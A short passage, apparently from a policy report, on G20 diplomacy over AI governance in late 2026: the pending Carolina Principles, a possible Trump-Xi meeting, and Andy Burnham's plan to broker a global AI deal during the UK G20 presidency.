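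As of 4 December 2026, G20 leaders had not formally approved the Carolina Principles, which they are due to consider at their summit in Florida in mid-December. Trump and Xi may also meet there and could put the Shenzhen understanding in writing. The wider summit may achieve less on AI because the United States has cut back the agenda, according to officials' accounts in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026). Britain holds the G20 presidency next, and its leader, Andy Burnham, wants to use it to broker a global AI agreement, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). He would need to persuade the United States, which has just asked the G20 not to create any new body to enforce such an agreement.
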